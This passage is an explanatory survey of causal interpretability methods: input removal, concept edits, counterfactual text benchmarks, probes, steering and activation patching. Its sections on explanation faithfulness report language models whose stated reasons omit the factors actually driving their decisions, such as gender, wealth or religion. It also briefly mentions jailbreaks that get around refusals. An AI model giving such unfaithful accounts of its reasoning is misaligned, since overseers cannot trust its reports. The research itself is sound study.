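Realistic changes can still miss reliance if they change only one input. In the boiler alarm, which computes x1 OR x2, either input can stand in for the other. It helps to compare the alarm with a network that computes x1 AND x2:

| Change | Output of x1 OR x2 | Output of x1 AND x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 1; set x1 to 0 | Stays 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Both are 1; set both to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
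| Both are 0; set x1 to 1 | Rises to 1 | Stays 0 |

Removing one input tests whether it is necessary for the output when the others are present. Adding one input to an otherwise blank case tests whether it is enough by itself. Only the second test reveals the reliance on x1 for OR, and only the first reveals it for AND. A picture of a dog may contain many features that are each enough to produce the label "dog", so covering them one at a time could suggest that none of them matters.

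Retraining hides redundancy even more. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, where both inputs are standard normal and their correlation is 0.9. A linear model retrained without one input uses the other in its place, and its average squared error rises by only 0.19. If it is retrained without both, the error rises by 3.8, twenty times as much. Hooker and Mentch note that one cannot calculate the joint importance of two inputs from their separate scores. They recommend removing or permuting pairs of inputs together and then retraining.

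Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, few enough to test, but blanking pairs will miss a case where any one of three inputs is enough to keep the output unchanged. Testing every combination would take more than a million runs per case. Blanking large groups of inputs together, and splitting only the groups that have an effect, takes fewer runs. If blanking a group changes the output but blanking either half alone does not, each half can probably substitute for the other.

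### Changing a concept in a picture

People usually want to know whether a network relies on a concept such as gender or the presence of a car. Changing such a concept means changing many pixels or words together, and the edit can alter other concepts too. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes doctors. To measure the effect of gender, one would ideally replace each man in the pictures with a woman who has the same clothes and posture. If the edit also removes a white coat, the measured effect will include the effect of the coat.

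For a concept that is either present or absent, they define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(image)|do(concept = 1)] − E[f(image)|do(concept = 0)]

This is defined like the average effect of an input, but for a concept. The result depends on the process that turns concepts into images. For example, pasting the same cutout of a car into every photograph may have a different effect from adding cars where drivers would park them. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, which is false for concepts that exclude each other, such as day and night.

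Goyal and colleagues first used pictures they could edit perfectly. Each showed a red or green bar, and a network had to tell whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. They varied how closely color went with orientation, then compared the true effect of color with three estimates. The first came from pairs of pictures made by a generative model. The second was the difference between the average outputs for red and green bars. The third was TCAV, which finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates pictures with a concept from those without it, and measures how the output changes as the activations move in that direction.

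| Red among horizontal and vertical bars | True effect | Generated pairs | Observed difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network did not use color, but color still correlated with its output because more of the horizontal bars were red. Only the generated pairs gave estimates close to the true effect.

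The generative model was a conditional variational autoencoder, which draws a picture from a class label, a concept and a random code for everything else. Changing the concept while keeping the label and the code should produce two pictures that differ only in that concept. Another method is to start from a real picture, estimate its code and redraw it with the concept changed. Explaining a particular case requires this second method, but it was much less accurate, giving 0.04 instead of 0.39 in the second row and 0.30 instead of 0.58 in the third.

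The generator learns from the same data as the classifier, so it can pick up the same correlations. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and changing a random label unrelated to the picture should have almost none. On colored handwritten digits, the generator passed both, with effects of 0.152 (out of a possible 0.2) and 0.003. Failing either check would suggest a problem with the generator, but a generator that always draws cars with bicycles could pass both.

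No perfect edits exist for photographs of celebrities, so the researchers measured how blond hair affected a classifier of men and women and compared their results with those from another generative model, StarGAN. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training pictures had blond hair, the two generators gave estimates of 0.51 and 0.52 from real pictures. The agreement is encouraging, but both generators could have changed makeup along with hair color.

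### Edited restaurant reviews

People can make more careful edits than a generator, at least to short texts. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could become positive, negative or unmentioned. In one simplified example, "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster", while the praise for the decor and the complaint about the waiter remain. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five other people then labeled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the intended change.

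With these texts, the researchers can directly compare how an aspect affects people's ratings with how it affects a model's predictions. They used BERT, an older language model that they trained to predict the number of stars.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Rise in people's ratings | Rise in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
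| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT's predictions responded to service and ambiance about 40% more strongly than people's ratings did, though Abraham and colleagues regard the two sets of effects as well aligned.

They then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect of an edit without seeing the edited text. A simple baseline did best overall. It looks for another real review with the aspects the edited one would have, and its prediction is the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. Most of the published methods, including TCAV, did worse on every measure.

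Human edits can also change more than they were meant to. Many of the reviews needed extensive rewriting, and the labelers checked only the four aspects and the overall rating, so a rewrite that also made a review angrier or shorter could have passed.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with an explicit causal graph for each of three tasks: screening job applicants, detecting diseases and predicting violence against nurses. Each graph contains at least eight concepts and specifies how they affect each other. A program draws values for the concepts, and the language model GPT-4o writes a text from those values, a template and some facts about the imagined author. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write a new text with the same template and author. GPT-4o always outputs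 its most probable next word, so the writing step adds no random variation.

Toker and colleagues scored explanation methods by the distance between predicted and actual effects, where 0 is perfect, and by how often the methods put the effects of two changes in the right order, where 1 is perfect. The best method matched each text with similar ones that GPT-4o had also written, using a model trained on the task to judge similarity. It scored 0.34 on distance and 0.74 on order. Asking a language model to write the edited text scored 0.55 and 0.49, although this approach had beaten matching on the restaurant reviews. They suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps only when human edits are the standard.

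The edits in the two benchmarks also measure different effects. In the restaurant reviews, an edit to one aspect should leave the others unchanged. In the job application data, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, because the causal graph has arrows from gender to both. A network that responded only to education could therefore show an effect of gender. That result is right if the question is what would happen if the applicant had been born a different gender, but not if the question is whether the network responds to gender itself.

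When a language model writes the edits, one can test for unwanted changes by having it rewrite the text back. *RATE* (2024) uses such double rewrites to measure how attributes of a text affect reward models, which score chatbots' answers. If the language model makes a formal answer informal and then formal again, perfect edits would restore the original score, so any difference comes from something else the rewriting changed. Comparing the informal version with the twice-rewritten one can also be fairer than comparing it with the original, since both rewrites have the language model's style. The check misses side effects that the second rewrite reverses, such as technical terms that disappear from the informal version and then return.

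### Comparing a language model's reasons with its behavior

Editing a prompt can test the reasons a language model gives for its answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and candidate B was a helpful 26-year-old woman who was good at solving problems. In 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time, up from 26%. Its explanations usually mentioned skills and age, but never gender. In one explanation of the original choice, it gave B's problem-solving as the deciding factor, and in one after the swap, it cited A's age and experience.

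To measure this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. A concept's effect was the distance between the distributions of answers before and after the edit. They compared it with how often the explanations implied that the concept mattered, and used the correlation between the two as a score for faithfulness, where 1 is best:

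| | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

With only 30 questions of each type, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models, but the individual cases are more informative. For a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, whose effect was 0.07.

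In another question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measuring, the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked who is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The explanations never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03.

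The explanations clearly left out the role of wealth, but it is less clear that citing the tasks was wrong. When the question mentions wealth, the model almost always answers "undetermined", so changing the tasks makes little difference. If wealth is removed, the model often picks the man who asked for help, which suggests that the tasks matter then. Changing one concept at a time misses this effect, much as it misses redundant inputs. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several together.

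Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a larger search on seven language models from 2025. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students, and wrote out their reasoning. Another language model read 30 applications from each task and proposed attributes that might matter. For each attribute, the researchers' program wrote two versions of many applications, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If an attribute has no effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. The researchers reported an attribute when the imbalance was statistically significant and the models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the changed pairs. By "bias" they mean only a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair.

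Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion than when it said they belonged to the majority religion. The model cited religion in only 12% of the pairs of applications where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's credit record in the other.

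Most of the reported effects were between 2 and 6 points. Across the three tasks, every reported gender effect favored women, and every reported effect of race or ethnicity favored minority groups. The search also found effects that nobody had suggested in advance. Two models approved more loans when applications were written in a formal tone, and one favored job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

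A language model checked whether the edits altered anything besides the intended attribute. This check removed 42% of the proposed attributes, but some odd edits still got through. In the loan example, the applicant is a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, an unlikely combination, so the tested model may have responded partly to the mismatch. Consistent results over thousands of applications make this a less likely explanation for the average effect but don't rule it out.

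A single changed decision is also weak evidence that the changed input mattered, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions on different runs. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, which is enough to estimate an average over many applications but not to show that religion decided a particular loan. Matton and colleagues' repeated runs can show an effect on a single question. They would also detect an attribute that helps some applicants and harms equally many others, which the larger search would miss because the effects balance out.

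The search can also miss an attribute because a model mentions it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant to the loan. The researchers count such a dismissal as citing the attribute, so their method would not report the attribute even if it changed the decision. To check whether the dismissal is true, one has to look only at whether editing the attribute changes the decision.

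## Information inside a network that is present but unused

Editing a prompt shows whether a detail affects a language model's answer, but not what happens in between. To study that, researchers look at activations, the numbers that a network's units compute on the way from input to output. The difference between observing and setting applies here too. Suppose a network has two inputs and a hidden layer of two units,

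h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

and its output is h1 + h2. The x2 terms cancel, so the output is 2·x1. Overwriting either unit changes the output, and anyone who sees both units can work out x2 exactly, as (h1 − h2)/2. But the output does not depend on x2. The layer contains x2 only because nothing has removed it.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe one that reads whether a text is positive or negative:

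1. Run the network on texts with known labels and record the activations of layer 12.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations. It gives each unit a weight and adds up the weighted activations. The network's own weights stay the same.
3. Test the probe on new texts.

In one example, a probe predicts sentiment from layer 12's activations with 92% accuracy, so sentiment is decodable from that layer. But training and testing the probe doesn't involve any later layers. The probe would be just as accurate if those layers ignored sentiment, or if someone deleted them.

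Some of a probe's accuracy can also come from the probe itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang showed that probes can learn randomly assigned labels, which nothing in training would lead a network to represent.

One can test whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its activations. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe, deleted the combination of activations it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing. Then they ran the rest of the network and measured its predictions. Joshi and colleagues cite the main result, that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the network's task.

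A similar gap exists in image networks. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of channels with their contributions to the output, estimated with integrated gradients. A channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image. To stop a network from recognizing one class of image, they needed to remove fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than when they chose them by activation.

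### Refusal at three levels

Chatbots refuse many harmful requests, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get around these refusals. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show which claims can be supported by evidence at each of Pearl's three levels.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
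| Intervention | Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Overwriting this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one jailbreak that worked, a particular change to the activations would have led to a refusal | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

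A layer's activations can predict a network's output without affecting it when a confounder influences both. Suppose an earlier layer detects violent words, and this affects both the layer under study and, by another route, whether the model refuses. The studied layer's activations will then predict refusal even if overwriting them doesn't change whether the model refuses.

### An audit of common methods

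Joshi and colleagues also compare what popular methods show with what people conclude from them. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations accurately as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers often treat these features as the network's own concepts. But different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that any one of them is correct. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers can't use that data to separate them.

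To label the features, researchers often have a language model read the texts that activate each one and write a description. They score the description by how well it predicts where the feature activates in new texts. The score measures association, and it can be high even for networks with random weights. Circuit discovery, which looks for a set of components that produces a behavior, does use interventions. It can show that removing one set of components changes the behavior, but removing other sets might change it too.

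A pilot study of 50 papers compared the wording of 185 claims with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. The figure drops to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" count only as names. A language model made the main annotations, and seven models agreed only moderately about the levels.

The scoring also places "encodes" and "computes" at the counterfactual level. This is debatable, since many researchers use "encodes" to mean "is decodable from", and "computes" usually describes how a network works in general rather than what would have happened in one run. The percentage therefore measures how much readers could misunderstand. Joshi and colleagues say that it does not show the findings to be unreliable.

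### Directions that predict a behavior but do not steer it

A probe's weights define a direction, a mix of changes to the units that raises the probe's estimate of a property. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. If the network uses the property, one might expect steering along the probe's direction to change the network's behavior.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this using a finding from behavioral economics. People take different risks after a loss they have settled than after one that exists only on paper. The researchers gave 756 pairs of prompts to the language model Gemma 3 4B, with one prompt in each pair describing a settled loss and the other a paper loss. They then subtracted the average layer 18 activations for one kind of prompt from those for the other. The resulting direction also separated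 new prompts of the two kinds.

They then asked the model to choose wagers between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. When the activations were one standard deviation further along the direction, the wager was 84 francs higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for the type of prompt, such as its topic and the amount at stake, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. When they steered the model along the direction, the median change in the wager was zero at all five strengths, and the average wager rose slightly whether they steered toward "settled" or toward "on paper".

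The researchers also asked the model directly whether each prompt described a settled outcome or one that existed only on paper. Steering along a similar direction, calculated from a larger set of prompts, barely changed its answers. Steering along such directions may therefore be a poor way to manipulate the concept, in which case the wager experiment provides little evidence about whether the model uses the concept in some other form.

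In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about places and things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 on, a probe perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the fictional ones. Removing one direction that separated the two kinds of question barely changed the model's next-word predictions.

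The network may still use the distinction. Galeone and colleagues found another direction that separated the questions equally well and was nearly at right angles to the first, so removing one leaves the other intact. They also removed the first direction just before the final step, where the network turns its activations into word scores, so earlier layers could already have used it.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found that the language model Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of 144 hazardous medical cases. A probe of its activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98% of the time. But setting 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder to the levels typical of detected cases corrected none of the 79 misses.

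The gap between the probe and the answers is probably smaller than it looks. A better program for reading the answers raised the measured share of hazards flagged from 45% to 73%. Also, 66% of the cases written by physicians were hazardous, compared with 6% of the real patient messages, so a probe that only recognized which source a case came from would already score 83%. The failed edit changed no answers, right or wrong, and may have been too weak, so it doesn't show that the features are unused. Strong steering along a different direction corrected 19 of the 79 misses and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

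*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote. Removing the direction did not completely erase the language, so it is only part of how the models represent language. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how a model handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases steered the model poorly and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of several probes steered it well. How well a direction separates cases therefore does not reliably predict what adding it will do.

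### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, so researchers don't have to invent a value or choose a direction. To find out which parts of a language model matter for naming the city of a monument, one could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and save the activations.
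3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Let everything after it run as usual.
4. Measure how much the difference between the scores has changed.
5. Repeat this for other components and other pairs of prompts.

If a is the original activation, a′ the replacement and M the difference between the scores, the effect is

Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

Replacing an activation a with the value a′ from another run is an intervention, do(a = a′). Doing this in both directions gives more information. Putting a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the output "Paris" depends on the original activation, and putting an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run tests whether that activation is enough to produce "Paris".

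### Gradient shortcuts

Patching requires a separate run for each component and each pair of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized language model, has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and far more individual units. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing all combinations of n components would take 2^n runs.

Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead:

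Δ ≈ (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

The dot means multiplying each derivative by the change in that activation and adding up the results. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The estimate is exact if M changes linearly between a and a′. It can fail in the same way as a saliency map, for example when M is flat near a but changes further away.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the shortcut with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They traced most of it to the way later layers respond to the patch. To correct for this, they added a term with second derivatives, either once for the whole patch or in five smaller steps:

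| Model and task | Error of the shortcut | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing a sentence with the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, same task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The shortcut can still be useful for ranking components. Its rank correlations with real patching ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, where 1 means the same order. On the GPT-2 task in the table, it found 19 of the 20 most important attention heads. But it ranked the head with the seventh-largest effect 27th, underestimating its effect by a factor of 4.4. Someone who patched only the shortcut's top 20 heads would have left that head untested.

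*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the results of attribution patching, a shortcut, and those of real patching in a model that controls robots (r = 0.09). *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the shortcut's error in GPT-2, so a few exact measurements can sometimes correct most of the error.

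### What real patching can miss

Even exact patching can miss a component that matters, because others may compensate. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two components, A and B. A outputs 5, and B, which runs later, outputs whatever is needed to bring the total to 5, which is normally 0. Setting A to 0 makes B output 5, so the total stays the same, although A supplied all of it in the original run. Holding B at 0 while setting A to 0 reveals A's contribution, because the total then falls to 0. *The Hydra Effect* reported that disabling one attention layer in language models caused another to compensate. Basu and colleagues suggest that compensation also explains why their feature edits had no effect, but they did not test this.

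A patch can also create an effect that doesn't occur in normal use. Each activation comes from a real run, but the combination may be off-distribution. Optimized edits carry an extra risk. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares swapping a model's whole state at one point with swapping only a part of it selected by a training procedure. The whole swap kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each word, were frozen. But the selected part also had effects by other routes, largely through those weights. Searching for an edit that works can therefore find a route that the whole swap hardly uses.

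A large effect from patching a component does not prove that the component is the only mechanism, or even that the computation takes place there. In a simple network where each layer receives only the output of the one before, copying all of any layer's activations from the Colosseum run reproduces that run's output exactly, so the result cannot show which layer connects the monument with its city. Joshi and colleagues note that a successful patch of a smaller set of components does not show whether other sets would work as well.

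### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". An example is the claim that the model would have answered "Rome" to the Eiffel Tower prompt if its layer 5 activations had been replaced with those from the Colosseum prompt. Pearl's procedure for such claims is to infer the hidden circumstances of the case, make the change, and work out the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that patching makes the change but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps.

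A neural network's program and weights are a causal model of how it produces its output, and researchers can repeat a run exactly, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. They can therefore check what the network would have output if layer 5, for example, had produced different values, by running the same prompt again with those values written into layer 5.

Their claim is much stronger for counterfactuals about concepts. Suppose someone asks whether Gemma would have declined to answer if its activations had marked Norlandia more strongly as invented. The question leaves open which activations to change. Galeone and colleagues tested two directions that each separated invented things from real ones almost perfectly. Adding the one calculated from average activations made the model invent more answers. Adding the one built from the output weights of words such as "Unfortunately"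 lowered the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Each experiment has a definite result, but the two suggest opposite answers to the question.

Steering a network along a probe's direction can change more than the concept the probe measures. Suppose two units have the values h1 = x + n and h2 = n, where x is the concept and n is unrelated to it. A perfect probe for x computes h1 − h2. The second unit is a suppressor in this probe, included only to remove n. If the network's output is h2, the output does not depend on x. Steering along the probe's direction still changes the output, because it raises h1 and lowers h2. A real change in x would change only h1 and leave the output the same.

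Joshi and colleagues ask for "controlled supervision", which could come from pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Comparing the activations within each pair shows which ones the concept changes. In the small example, this would show that x affects only h1. Such pairs are harder to find for real concepts. Replacing "Norlandia" with "Norway" in a prompt changes whether the named country exists, but it also changes the spelling of the name and how often that name appeared in the training data.
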